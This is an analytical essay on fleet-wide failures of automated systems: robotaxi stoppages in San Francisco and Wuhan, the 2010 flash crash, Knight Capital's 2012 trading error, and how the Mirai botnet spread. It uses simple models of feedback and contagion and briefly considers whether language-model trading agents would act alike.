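Waymo counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the area between noon and 11 p.m., an average of almost two per car. Not all of them happened at dark traffic lights, and some were due to ordinary congestion or the behaviour of other drivers. In over 96% of cases the car eventually drove on by itself, so at most 63 had to be retrieved. This agrees with the "more than 60" that city officials gave at a hearing the following March (Frances Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Some of the retrieved cars had parked out of the way of traffic.

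The judge had also asked how long the cars stood still. Waymo gave the number of stops but not their length, so the number of cars stationary at any one moment is unknown. It can't have been anywhere near the model's threshold. Even if all the stops had fallen between 5 and 11 p.m. and lasted 20 minutes on average, about 90 cars would have been standing at a typical moment. If all 829 cars had stopped together, they would have been about a fortieth of the number that Manhattan's threshold implies, in an area perhaps two-thirds as large.

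Fire engines and city buses got stuck behind the disabled cars. The fire department's deputy chief told the hearing that a Waymo had encroached on an emergency scene and that a firefighter had to deal with it. Waymo knew of two cases in which emergency workers had moved its cars by hand, and in its filing it declined to speculate about what had happened to the other cars.

Part of the explanation is that dark traffic lights made these cars hesitate, so they tended to stop at junctions, where one car can obstruct two streets. The model's cars stop at random places. The rest of the explanation is what counts as harm. It takes thirteen disabled cars per kilometre per lane to cut a city into pieces, but only one to block a fire engine in a narrow street.

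### Wuhan and its missing explanation

The Wuhan stops were accidental, but they match the hacking scenario more closely than the San Francisco ones because they happened almost at once rather than over an evening. At the model's threshold of 13 stopped cars per kilometre per lane, the 100 or so Apollo Go cars that stopped in Wuhan would be enough for less than four kilometres of a two-lane road. They caused harm because they stopped on fast main roads, where the drivers behind them had little time to react and the passengers could not simply step out onto a pavement.

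The official cause remains unclear. Police reported a "system failure" that was still under investigation (Reuters, 2026). An automated voice in one of the cars cited a "network issue" after about half an hour, according to Jiemian's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, and Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thought a communication failure was the most likely reason so many cars stopped together. 凤凰网科技 says the lost connection to the cloud was the root cause of the accident but names no source. On 2 April, an official at Wuhan's transport bureau promised that the city would publish its findings. Five months later, the Chinese trade site FintecDaily (金融科技日报, 2026) reported in *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆* that Apollo Go had still not disclosed what went wrong or what it had changed. No official finding seems to have appeared since.

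If the cars stopped because they lost their network link, anyone able to cut that link could stop them again without hacking any of them. If a faulty update or a bug in the driving software stopped them, a better network would not help. Other operators can't check whether they share the flaw until they know what made the cars stop.

The advice about compartments that follows from the model applies especially strongly here, because a city's fleet that depends on one cloud service is a single compartment, however many cars it contains. If the same cars had been divided among five independent control centres, a failure in one would have stranded about 20 cars, and the other 80 or so could have kept running and perhaps picked up some of the stranded passengers.

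### Why a safe stop is not safe for a fleet

Stopping, the "minimal risk" response, makes sense for one car on a city street. A stationary car can't run anybody over, other drivers will go round it, and somebody will soon come to help.

Each of these reassurances depends on the other cars still working. Drivers can go round a stopped car only if the lane beside it is free, and ten times as many stopped cars block a two-lane road in a hundred times as many places. Help arrives quickly only if few cars need it at once, because a company hires only enough remote assistants and tow trucks for ordinary days. TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) reports a similar worry among industry analysts, that the designers of the safe stop may not have considered how a large-scale failure would affect public traffic.

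In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith questions whether stopping in a live lane should count as a safe state even for one car. He had pressed for years to have a lower limit written into the standard that defines the levels of driving automation. A level 4 car is supposed to cope without a human driver. If it pauses in an active lane to wait for remote help, where no human driver would pause, Smith says it arguably belongs at level 3, where a person must be ready to take over. The label matters because a company that calls its cars level 4 is telling a city that nobody needs to stand by.

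Smith also objects to treating each car as if it were alone. Pictures from San Francisco showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Such cars have to be freed in a particular order, and staff who handle requests first come, first served may spend time on a car that can't move until another one does. Smith suspected that companies had poor systems for sorting and assigning requests when there were too many to answer, and that this could make delays grow well beyond what a staff shortage alone would cause. He wrote this before Waymo had given its explanation, and he marked it as speculation. Waymo's account a few days later confirmed the backlog but not the poor sorting.

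Cars must sometimes stop, even if they block traffic, because a car that keeps moving when it can't detect its surroundings properly, or when its software may have been hacked, could kill someone. A more promising approach is to have the car do a little more by itself before it stops, such as pulling over to the kerb or leaving a fast road at the next exit. In June 2026, according to 凤凰网科技, Chinese officials completed the final draft of a compulsory national standard along these lines. It requires the car to handle the situation with its own systems when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails, and forbids leaving the problem to remote staff.

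### What Waymo and the regulators changed

Three days after the blackout, Waymo responded publicly in *Autonomously navigating the real world*, which describes the confirmation requests as a precaution from the service's early days, when it had fewer cars. Waymo promised to adapt them to the fleet's present size. By the end of January, the company had installed an alarm for surges in requests about dark traffic lights. It could also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there would have the reason for the dark lights and request help less often. At the March hearing, Waymo's director of product management told the city that cars would no longer need to contact remote assistance about dark lights during a region-wide outage.

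This addresses the cause of the queue and should prevent a repeat of that evening. It also replaces many separate human judgements with one instruction to the whole fleet, so if somebody marks the wrong region, or a junction is dangerous for a reason the map doesn't show, every car there will confidently make the same mistake. The instruction also has to reach the cars over a network, and a large power cut may take down the mobile masts. Smith raised that possibility and noted that he did not know what backup links Waymo had.

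Waymo accepted less responsibility before the regulator than before the city. At the hearing, its manager for incident response accepted full responsibility for "communication gaps" that evening. In its January filing, Waymo told the Public Utilities Commission that the blackout had raised no safety or reliability issue for the commission's new rules to address. It said its cars had coped in the great majority of cases and that it had already found the improvements it needed. Because a few dozen cars in the wrong places are enough to hold up the fire service, the company should not be judged by its average car, though its account of that car is fair.

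San Francisco's head of emergency management, Mary Ellen Carroll, objected at the hearing that police officers and firefighters were becoming "default roadside assistance" for the robotaxis, as Gioino (2026) reported in *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*. In terms of Varian's model, part of the effort needed to keep the system working had moved from the cars' owner to people who gained nothing from the cars. Smith makes the same point about emergency services in San Francisco and Austin, which he thinks are subsidising the industry. He and the law professor Matt Wansley had earlier called for emergency plans that cover lost communications and overwhelmed remote staff, drawn up with local officials, who know the streets best but have the least power over the companies.

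China's response was much broader. In April 2026, three government agencies, including the industry ministry, called in officials from cities with robotaxis and told them to carry out safety reviews. Regulators also stopped issuing new permits for level 4 cars, according to unnamed sources in The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). The freeze kept companies from expanding their fleets, starting new trials or entering more cities, though Reuters could not confirm it at the time, according to The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports*. After the industry-wide review ended in late June, some cities gradually resumed issuing permits, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026), which also relies on unnamed sources.

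Freezing permits for the whole industry after one company's failure makes more sense if the fault was the principle of stopping wherever the car happens to be, which other companies may well have shared, than if it lay in Baidu's servers. Whatever the cause turns out to be, a freeze also keeps the number of cars that can fail together from growing, although it doesn't shrink existing fleets. Apollo Go stayed off Wuhan's roads for about four months. In early August, 凤凰网科技 reported that people could again order its cars in three districts, which FintecDaily describes as outlying areas, away from the busiest roads of the centre. Restricting the cars to these districts limits the harm a second failure could do, whether or not anybody intended that.

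The United States had no federal law on the safety of automated vehicles when Gioino compared the two countries in May 2026, and a bipartisan bill to create one was still a draft. California's Department of Motor Vehicles has since shown that a state can act quickly. On 11 November it barred Waymo from the state's freeways because of how the company's cars drove, not because of a mass stoppage. Paoletto (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that three Waymos had entered a closed construction zone on Highway 101, and another car had tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic. Nobody was hurt at the construction site. Three is a small number, but three cars making the same error at one site suggests a shared flaw.

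Waymo's cars have also kept getting stuck in groups. After the fireworks on 4 July 2026, dozens of them were stuck in heavy traffic near San Francisco's Presidio, and some ran out of charge and had to wait for a tow truck, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. A jam of mostly human drivers disabled the robotaxis, which then made the jam worse. The cars' batteries were a shared weakness that a blackout alarm would not have detected.

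The storm of 18 November caused less disruption. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that several cars caused traffic jams on flooded streets before Waymo paused its service. This time the company had followed the forecast and taken some cars off the road in advance, and it halted the rest at about 11 in the morning. One of them still blocked a flooded junction at Oak and Cole Streets. Taking some cars off the road beforehand is a crude measure that works for almost any kind of failure, if somebody foresees it. Forecasters can warn of a storm a day ahead, but Wuhan's police learned of the failure there from drivers already stuck behind the cars.

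## The flash crash of 6 May 2010 and the Knight Capital failure of 2012

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices were already down about 4% when they fell another 5 to 6% in four and a half minutes. They regained most of that within half an hour, and no news explained either movement. Exchanges record every trade, so economists have reconstructed this "flash crash" in far more detail than anyone has reconstructed the stoppage in Wuhan, but they still disagree about what caused the crash. On 1 August 2012, a software error at Knight Capital, one of the largest firms trading American shares, sent millions of unintended orders to the exchanges. Knight bore most of the resulting loss.

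The programs at the centre of both events were simple and followed fixed rules. Knight's failure was an accident. During the flash crash, one trader was illegally placing fake orders, though he probably didn't cause the crash.

### Futures, liquidity and market makers

The crash began in a futures contract called the E-mini. A future is an agreement to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date. The E-mini tracks the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, and pays out in cash. The buyer of one contract gains $50 for every point the index rises, and the seller loses as much. A fund that owns shares and fears a fall can sell E-minis. If prices do fall, it gains on the contracts roughly what it loses on the shares. This is called *hedging*, and it is much quicker than selling hundreds of different shares.

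Investors who want to sell seldom arrive in the same second as investors who want to buy. In *market making*, intermediaries buy from the seller and hold the contracts, often for only seconds, until a buyer arrives. Some intermediaries are high-frequency traders, whose programs can buy and sell many times a second. A market is *liquid* if people can trade a large amount quickly without moving the price much, which depends on how many others are ready to take the opposite side. Volume, the number of contracts traded, does not measure liquidity, because the same contract is counted again each time it changes hands.

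### From 2.32 to 3.08 p.m.

Two American regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, had their staff write the official account, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, published in September 2010. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) quote its timeline at length in *The Flash Crash*. At 2.32 p.m. New York time, after a day of bad economic news from Europe, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge its shares. The official report did not name the company, but others later identified it as Waddell & Reed. Its program aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how long the order took.

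At first there were enough buyers. High-frequency traders and other intermediaries bought some of the contracts, and long-term investors bought others. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets, bought E-minis while selling shares or SPY, a fund that tracks the same index and trades like a share. This moved part of the selling pressure from the E-mini market to the stock market.

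By 2.41 p.m. the high-frequency traders had bought about 3,300 more contracts than they had sold. They then began to sell, in competition with the fund. With few long-term buyers left, they sold more and more to one another. In the 14 seconds before the market paused, they traded over 27,000 contracts, but their net holdings rose by only about 200. By then, the waiting buy orders totaled fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day.

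At 28 seconds past 2.45, a safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. It guards against chains of *stop orders*, which are instructions to sell automatically once the price falls to a chosen level. When few buyers are left, one sale can push the price down to the level that sets off the next. The safeguard pauses trading if a chain would move the index by more than 6 points, which was then about half a percent. During the pause traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no order could go through. When trading resumed the price steadied, and it soon began to rise.

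The pause covered only the E-mini, and some shares fell furthest after it. The consulting firm Accenture traded at $39.98 at 2.46 p.m., at one cent at 2.49 and at $39.51 at 2.50. The one-cent price came from a "stub quote", a placeholder that a trading firm posts when it has to offer some price but doesn't want to trade. One buyer paid almost $100,000 for an Apple share. Between 2.40 and 3 p.m., traders and ordinary investors made over 20,000 trades, in more than 300 shares and funds, at prices at least 60% away from their 2.40 levels. Many of these trades came from stop orders that people had set as a precaution. The exchanges later cancelled the trades, but an investor who had sold at half price had to bear the loss because the sale fell short of the 60% threshold. By 3.08 p.m. most prices were back near their earlier level.

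### How the selling could feed on itself

The selling program treated higher volume as a sign that the market could absorb more sales. Suppose traders exchange 10,000 contracts in one minute and the program sells 900 in the next. If fast traders then pass contracts among themselves until volume reaches 40,000 a minute, the program sells 3,600, even though no new investors have arrived to buy them.

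To see when this gets out of hand, let $B$ be the volume that would have occurred anyway, and let $k$ be the number of times each contract sold by the program changes hands before somebody keeps it, counting the program's own sale as the first. The volume $V_t$ in minute $t$ is then

$$V_t = B + 0.09\,k\,V_{t-1} .$$

If $0.09k$ is below 1, volume settles at $B/(1-0.09k)$. If it is above 1, each minute's selling generates more than enough volume to justify still more selling in the next. The factor $0.09k$ works like the factor $g$ by which each driver shrinks or enlarges a disturbance in traffic. With $B$ at 10,000 contracts a minute, the results are:

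| Times each contract changes hands ($k$) | Volume per minute settles at | Program sells per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11,000 | 990 |
| 4 | 15,600 | 1,400 |
| 8.3 | about 40,000 | about 3,600 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 9,000 |
| 12 | keeps growing | keeps growing until the order is complete |

Between the first row and the third the program's speed almost quadruples, though its instructions and the outside demand are the same.

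The real figures fit the third row surprisingly well. On the three days before the crash, traders exchanged an average of 99 E-minis a second, or about 5,900 a minute. At that pace the program would have sold about 530 a minute and needed some two hours and twenty minutes. It took about twenty minutes and sold an average of 3,750 a minute, seven times as fast. Much of the extra volume must have come from frightened investors rather than from reselling, so the match doesn't show that $k$ was 8.3, but the program reacted to both kinds of volume in the same way.

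James Angel, a finance professor at Georgetown University, described the fund's sale to the Los Angeles Times (2010) as "a case of sloppy order execution". The fund had handled an earlier sale better. According to the official report, it sold 75,000 contracts over more than five hours that time, using people as well as programs that took price and time into account.

### Whether one trader caused it

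The exchange's owner, CME Group (2010), replied to the official report the next day. It maintained that its markets had functioned properly and that the fund's hedge was legitimate. The fund had made less than 5% of all sales in the steepest three and a half minutes, and had sold more than half its contracts while prices were rising.

These figures agree with the official ones. The program had sold about 35,000 contracts by the time of the pause, which left 40,000, or 53%, for the recovery. A share below 5% is also consistent with the feedback, because a program that aims at 9% of the previous minute's volume will sell less than 9% of the current minute's volume whenever trading is speeding up. If volume doubles every minute, its share will be 4.5%.

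Share of volume is also a poor measure of pressure, because a contract that fast traders resell ten times counts ten times. Kirilenko and colleagues had confidential records of every E-mini trade, including the accounts on both sides, so they could see who ended up holding the contracts. Between 2.32 p.m. and the pause, long-term sellers sold 33,944 more contracts than long-term buyers bought, which is almost exactly the number the program sold in that time. Without the program, long-term buying and selling would have nearly balanced if the other investors had traded as they did, but they might not have, because the falling price influenced them too. The intermediaries together never held more than about 6,000 contracts, so other traders, including arbitrageurs who sold shares in return, had to buy the remaining 28,000 or so.

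This supports the official account, though less independently than it seems. All four authors had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors, and the official report drew on an early version of their analysis.

Their most disputed finding is that high-frequency traders did not detectably change how they traded while prices fell. On the preceding days, these firms accounted for about 34% of "aggressive" selling, which means selling at once to the best waiting buyer. But they made 55% of such sales just before the price dropped a step, because they were quick enough to fill the last buy orders at the higher price. They did much the same on 6 May. Slower market makers did change their pattern, and fewer of them were active.

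In a 2011 version of the paper, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders had not triggered the crash but had made it worse. The abstract published in 2017 keeps only the finding that they traded as usual. Both conclusions can be true, because taking the last good offer does much more harm when no other replaces it. The fast traders could therefore have amplified the crash without changing how they traded. The statistical finding is also less certain than it sounds, because thirteen minutes of falling prices may be too few to reveal a change.

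Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, look for the weakness in the links between markets. The fund's own trading data showed them that half its sell orders were limit orders, which wait for a buyer at a stated price, and half were market orders, which sell at once. The data firm Nanex had argued instead that the program never sold aggressively. Yueshen explains their main finding in INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*. Arbitrage normally gives a seller in one market access to the buyers in all the others, but it broke down shortly before the crash, and the fund had to rely on buyers of E-minis alone. At the widest gap, anyone could have bought E-minis for over 1% less than buyers of SPY were offering, but hardly anyone did. Menkveld and Yueshen estimate that the fund, which had been blamed for the crash,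 itself lost between $98.6 million and $229.8 million, or 2.4% to 5.6% of the order, by selling too cheaply.

Menkveld and Yueshen's explanation that a lack of arbitrage deepened the crash seems to conflict with the official account, in which arbitrage spread the crash to shares. The two accounts may both be right about different minutes, since arbitrage moves selling pressure from one market to another without removing it. Cutting the link protects shares but keeps the selling pressure in the E-mini. Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence "suggestive" and don't know why the link failed.

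### The case against Navinder Sarao

In 2015, American authorities blamed the crash partly on Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded on his own account from London. Sarao was *spoofing*, or placing orders he intended to cancel, to give a false impression of supply or demand. His program placed large sell orders slightly above the market price and moved them as the price changed, so that they rarely went through. If these orders caused the flash crash, it was an attack that cost very little to carry out.

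Navinder Singh Sarao pleaded guilty in November 2016 to one count of wire fraud and one of spoofing, and admitted to conduct from January 2009 to April 2014 (Department of Justice, *United States v. Navinder Singh Sarao*). Neither offence requires proof that he caused a crash. The CFTC (2016) stated that his orders had repeatedly distorted E-mini prices for years. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reports that a judge sentenced him in January 2020 to a year of home detention rather than jail because he had helped the government identify other cheats.

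One argument against blaming Navinder Sarao for the crash is that he spoofed for more than five years and the E-mini collapsed like this only once.

Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, a draft paper, examined millisecond-level records of both waiting orders and completed trades. In the hour before the crash, sell orders came to outweigh buy orders, but only at prices well away from the market, which is consistent with Sarao's method. On the days they sampled, however, an imbalance that far from the market price had almost no effect on later prices. They judged it highly unlikely that he caused the crash, and found that the fund's order, combined with market conditions at the time, was enough to explain it. They couldn't rule out that other firms' programs watched those distant orders and withdrew because of them, since nobody outside the firms knows how their programs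 worked.

Aldrich and colleagues also raised delayed trade data as a possible cause of the crash. As the crash began, reports of SPY trades started to reach the market late. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the system began to mark the reports as late, and prices recovered immediately afterwards. Traders may have withdrawn because they couldn't trust their data, and returned when they could. If so, the five-second pause contributed less to the recovery than is usually thought. They call this explanation preliminary, and the delays may simply have been a symptom of heavy trading.

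### The trigger and the fragility behind it

The fund's order is the best candidate for the *trigger*, the event that set off the crash. But a trigger can cause a crash only if there is also *fragility*, a state of the market in which one event can do wide harm. At the start of the day, orders to buy more than 100,000 E-minis were waiting, enough to absorb all 75,000 that the fund was selling, though not all at good prices. By 2.45 p.m., orders for only 1,050 remained, which the fund's selling program would have used up in less than half a minute at its average speed. In *Crash Cart*, his October statement on the official report, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) found "no one culprit", and the collapse of those waiting orders is a good reason to agree with him about the cause.

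A different trigger might also have caused the crash. In a simulation by Aldrich and colleagues, the probability of another flash crash depends on the ratio of fast traders that use up liquidity to slower, long-term investors. That ratio is a property of the whole market, so testing the fund's program alone would not have revealed it. Market makers also have little reason to prevent such a crash. Staying ready to buy is expensive, so they keep only enough capacity for ordinary days, as robotaxi companies do with remote assistants. Market makers in the E-mini had no duty to keep trading.

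High message traffic alone wasn't enough to cause the crash either. On 9 August 2011, another tense day, the exchange handled a record number of messages, and the E-mini followed a path similar to that of 6 May 2010 but without the sudden plunge.

### One server out of eight

Knight Capital handled about 10% of all trading in American shares. The SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), traces the 2012 failure to Power Peg, a function the firm had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg was part of a program that split a customer's "parent" order into smaller "child" orders for the exchanges. A counter stopped Power Peg once the child orders had filled the parent. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the program and did not check whether Power Peg still worked without it.

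In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that was due to start on 1 August. The new code reused the signal that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers when copying the code, and no second person checked the work. When trading opened on 1 August, the seven updated servers handled their orders correctly. On the eighth, the same signal activated Power Peg, which sent child orders continuously because it received no notice that the parent order was complete.

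Knight turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes, an average of almost 19,000 per order. It ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies, and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in another 74. Getting out of these positions cost more than $460 million.

Knight had several chances to catch the error. From about 8 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned "Power Peg disabled", but these were not designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. The unwanted shares piled up in an account with a $2 million limit. Their value reached more than 3,000 times that limit, but trading continued because the limit was not connected to the order system. While the orders were still going out, engineers guessed that the new code was at fault and removed it from the seven servers that were working correctly. Power Peg then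 started on those as well, so all eight servers were malfunctioning.

Within the firm, this was a weakest-link failure, since the seven working servers did nothing to limit the damage the eighth could do. It also tests the idea that owners will take enough care if they bear the loss themselves. Knight bore nearly all of this loss, and checking the eight servers again would have cost almost nothing. The firm had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system without asking what else could send wrong orders. A federal rule already required brokers to have controls against such orders, and Knight had conducted its own review and concluded that it complied.

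### Why Knight's error stayed mostly with Knight

Knight's failure also affected other traders. In 75 stocks, Knight made over a fifth of all trades and helped to move the price by more than 5%. In 37 of those, the price moved by more than 10% and Knight made over half the trades. Some traders got worse prices as a result and others got better ones, but the rest of the market kept trading.

One reason is that Knight's mistaken purchases and sales largely offset each other. The difference was about $0.35 billion, less than a tenth of the $4.1 billion that the fund sold in one direction. The E-mini also represents the whole market, and traders use its price to set their own. A strange price in one of Knight's 154 stocks gave them little information about the value of any other.

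Power Peg's order rate also depended only on its own faulty code, so other traders' reactions couldn't speed it up, whereas the fund's program sold faster the more others traded. Knight's counterparties had good reason to stay in the market, since a firm that keeps buying at rising prices is attractive to anyone who has shares to sell and believes the price is wrong. In 2010, potential buyers couldn't tell whether the price was wrong or someone knew of very bad news.

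None of this was the result of careful design. If the same server had sold E-minis on an afternoon when traders were nervous, the outcome might have been much closer to that of 2010. More people could also have been hurt if Knight had gone out of business, because other brokers sent it their customers' orders. The loss left Knight seriously short of capital, and it merged with a competitor the following July.

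The two events also differ less in who lost money than they first appear to. If Menkveld and Yueshen are right, the fund in 2010 lost a great deal of money through its own program, as Knight did in 2012. In 2010, however, thousands of others lost money too.

### Language models that trade

Traders now use language models that can read the news, which the programs of 2010 and 2012 could not do. This creates another way for many agents to act at once. In 2013, as Yueshen recalls, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and announced explosions at the White House, and share prices briefly crashed. The false message had this effect because so many traders, human and automated, watched the same source.

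Agents can act alike because they copy one another or because they draw the same conclusion from the same information. Most of the experimental evidence concerns copying, and it is fairly reassuring. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), by the Federal Reserve economists Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee, repeats classic herding experiments with language models in place of people. Each trader receives a private hint about an asset's value and can see what earlier traders did. The models relied on their own hints more than people do and followed the crowd less, though instructions to maximise profit could lead them to follow it.

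But the traders in the experiment receive different hints. Real trading agents that run on the same model may read the same headline at the same second and interpret it the same way, and refusing to follow the crowd offers no protection if they all agree from the start. A simulated market by Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) gives some reason to worry about this. Language models priced an asset close to its known value and produced much smaller bubbles than people usually do, but their strategies also varied less than people's. That similarity is harmless while the value is known, as it was in the simulation, but nobody was sure of the value of assets on 6 May 2010.

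Instructions can restore some variety. In *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (2025), the economist Alejandro Lopez-Lira told models in a simulated market to act as value investors, trend followers or market makers, and they kept to those roles, so two copies of one model may behave quite differently. He also warned that similar prompts could lead models to make similar trades. If so, two firms that copied the same prompt template may be more alike than they realise.

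There is much less evidence from real markets. In autumn 2025 the start-up Nof1 gave six language models from different developers $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency futures, with the same instructions and data. Two made money and four lost money, some of them more than half their stake. This suggests that different models don't all trade alike. But it was one short contest with borrowed money, in which luck matters a lot, and no model was entered twice.

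The International Monetary Fund's *Global Financial Stability Report* of October 2024 examined investment funds that use AI. These funds replaced their holdings about once a month, while a typical actively managed share fund did so less than once a year, and several traded more heavily in the turmoil of March 2020. This observed behaviour predates trading by modern language models, and heavy trading in a crisis doesn't prove that the funds were selling the same things. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that firms relying on similar models could take similar positions and make a crisis worse, though this was a judgement about the future rather than a finding about past trades.

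The selling program of 2010 gives a way to estimate how much similarity between agents would matter. When one program sells 9% of recent volume, its selling feeds on itself without limit only if each contract changes hands more than eleven times. If four funds read the same news and started the same program in the same minute, they would together sell 36% of recent volume, and each contract would need to change hands only three times.

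## The Mirai botnet and attacks from badly secured devices

Unlike Knight Capital, which paid for most of the damage its own program did, the owner of a hijacked security camera usually pays nothing and may never find out, because the camera keeps recording while it helps take someone else's website offline. A *botnet* is a collection of such machines, all infected with a program that lets an attacker control them at once. In a *denial-of-service attack*, they send a server so much traffic that it can't answer its real visitors. The traffic comes from thousands of ordinary homes, so the victim can't stop it by blocking one source.

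In 2016 a botnet called Mirai launched attacks from several hundred thousand badly secured cameras, video recorders and home routers. Mirai used no machine learning, but an infected camera acted somewhat like an agent because it searched for new devices to infect without anyone directing it.

### How Mirai spread

In *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, Antonakakis, April and colleagues (2017) followed the botnet for seven months. Each infected device contacted internet addresses at random. When another device answered, Mirai tried to log in with factory-set usernames and passwords. The original list had only 62 pairs. If one worked, the attacker's servers installed Mirai on the new device, which then began searching too.

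Makers often gave every unit of a model the same password, so one entry on Mirai's password list could open every unit whose owner had not changed it. Mirai spread from device to device through this shared flaw. As a result, the mix of infected devices depended heavily on the market shares and design choices of a few electronics companies.

To measure the spread, Antonakakis and colleagues used a "network telescope", a block of 4.7 million internet addresses where researchers only listen. A device that picks addresses at random will hit such a block about once in 840 tries. Mirai's probes carried a recognisable mark, which only three addresses had produced before the outbreak. The telescope received marked probes from 55.4 million addresses, far more than the number of infected devices, because internet providers keep giving their customers new addresses. The researchers therefore counted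 the devices that were sending probes at the start of each hour, and the highest count was about 600,000.

The outbreak began on 1 August 2016 with a two-hour search from a single address at a hosting company. About forty minutes after it ended, 834 devices started searching within one minute. Mirai had infected 11,000 devices after ten minutes and 64,500 after 20 hours. The number of infected devices doubled about every 75 minutes early on, but growth must have slowed soon, because at that rate 11,000 devices would have become more than 600 million by the end of the 20 hours. Some older worms spread faster, such as Blaster, which attacked desktop computers and doubled every nine minutes. Mirai may have been slower because its hosts had little computing power, or because guessing passwords often fails.

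The number of infected devices stayed between 200,000 and 300,000 for much of September. It reached 600,000 at the end of November, after a new version of Mirai began exploiting a flaw in how internet providers remotely manage customers' routers. That version caused an outage at Deutsche Telekom, which soon repaired its routers through automatic updates. By late February 2017, about 100,000 infected devices remained.

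### The attacks on Krebs, OVH and Dyn

On 21 September 2016, Mirai hit the website of Brian Krebs, a journalist who writes about computer crime, with 623 gigabits of traffic per second. The site had suffered 269 attacks since 2012, and this one was 35 times the average size. In one sample of the attacking addresses, 96% were also scanning for new victims with traffic that carried Mirai's signature. Mirai also attacked the French hosting company OVH that month, and OVH reported more than 1 terabit (1,000 gigabits) per second, according to Bursztein's *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet*.

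If 200,000 to 300,000 devices took part in the attack on Krebs, each had to send only two or three megabits per second, less than a high-definition film needs. Cloudflare (2026), a company that filters traffic for more than 20% of the web, gives rough figures for what attacks of different sizes can do. At 2.5 megabits per device, they translate into these numbers of Mirai devices:

| Effect of the attack | Traffic per second | Devices needed |
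|---|---|---|
| Overwhelms a server or website | 100 megabits | 40 |
| Takes most unprotected data centres offline | 100 gigabits | 40,000 |
| Strains major internet infrastructure | 1 terabit | 400,000 |
| Equals the capacity of Cloudflare's whole network | 500 terabits | 200 million |

The devices' traffic adds up, and an attack succeeds once the total exceeds what the target can handle. That limit varies widely between targets. The few dozen cameras in a small office building could take an unprotected website offline, but even the whole of Mirai would fail against a well-defended one. A single camera adds little to an attack, but it matters while Mirai is spreading because it can infect other devices.

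The attack on Dyn on 21 October harmed far more people than its direct target. Dyn ran part of the system that turns a website's name into the numerical address a browser needs. When Mirai flooded Dyn's servers, many people couldn't reach Amazon, Netflix, PayPal, Reddit or Twitter, because those companies all depended on Dyn, even though their own computers were working. Antonakakis and colleagues think the attacker was probably after gaming services, since the targeted addresses all had links to Sony's PlayStation. About 71% of the attacking addresses matched Mirai's, so other machines may have taken part.

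By then many people could run such attacks, because someone had published Mirai's code at the end of September. The researchers found 33 groups of control servers that shared no infrastructure with one another. Between late September and February they recorded about 15,200 attacks, on targets that included Minecraft servers, an Italian politician's website and a Russian cooking blog. The operators also attacked one another, and 47 of the 484 control servers were targets of Mirai attacks.

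### The reproduction number

Epidemiologists describe contagion with the *reproduction number*, $R$. For a botnet, $R$ is the average number of new infections that one infected device causes before somebody cleans it. Each round of infections is larger than the last if $R$ is above 1, and the outbreak dies out if $R$ is below 1.

Suppose that there are a million cameras, and that an infected one contacts four others before its owner restarts it, which removes the infection. If all the cameras still have their factory passwords, it infects all four, so $R$ starts at $R_0 = 4$. If a share $s$ of the cameras have passwords of their own, only the rest of the attempts succeed:

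$$R = R_0(1-s), \quad\text{which is below 1 when}\quad s > 1-\frac{1}{R_0}.$$

Here the critical share is 75%. The table starts with 100 infected cameras and shows how many new infections occur in later rounds.

| Cameras secured | $R$ | After 1 round | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.2 | 120 | about 620 | about 3,800 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 80 | about 11 | about 1 |

With 80% secured, the outbreak reaches only about 500 cameras, although 200,000 still have factory passwords, because an infected camera infects fewer than one other on average before its owner restarts it. With 70% secured, the infection grows until so many weak cameras already have it that each infected camera passes it to only one more on average. A restarted camera can catch Mirai again if its password stays the same, so about 50,000 would be infected at any time. Securing another 10% of the cameras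 would reduce that number to almost none.

This is much more encouraging than the weakest-link rule, under which a single badly secured camera would be enough. The same reasoning applies to harmful instructions that AI agents pass to one another, if the instructions spread by copying.

The share needed for Mirai itself was probably higher than 75%. Antonakakis and colleagues measured its doubling time but not its reproduction number, which also depends on how long a device stays infected. In a simple model, if infections last $D$ hours on average and their number doubles every $T$ hours, then

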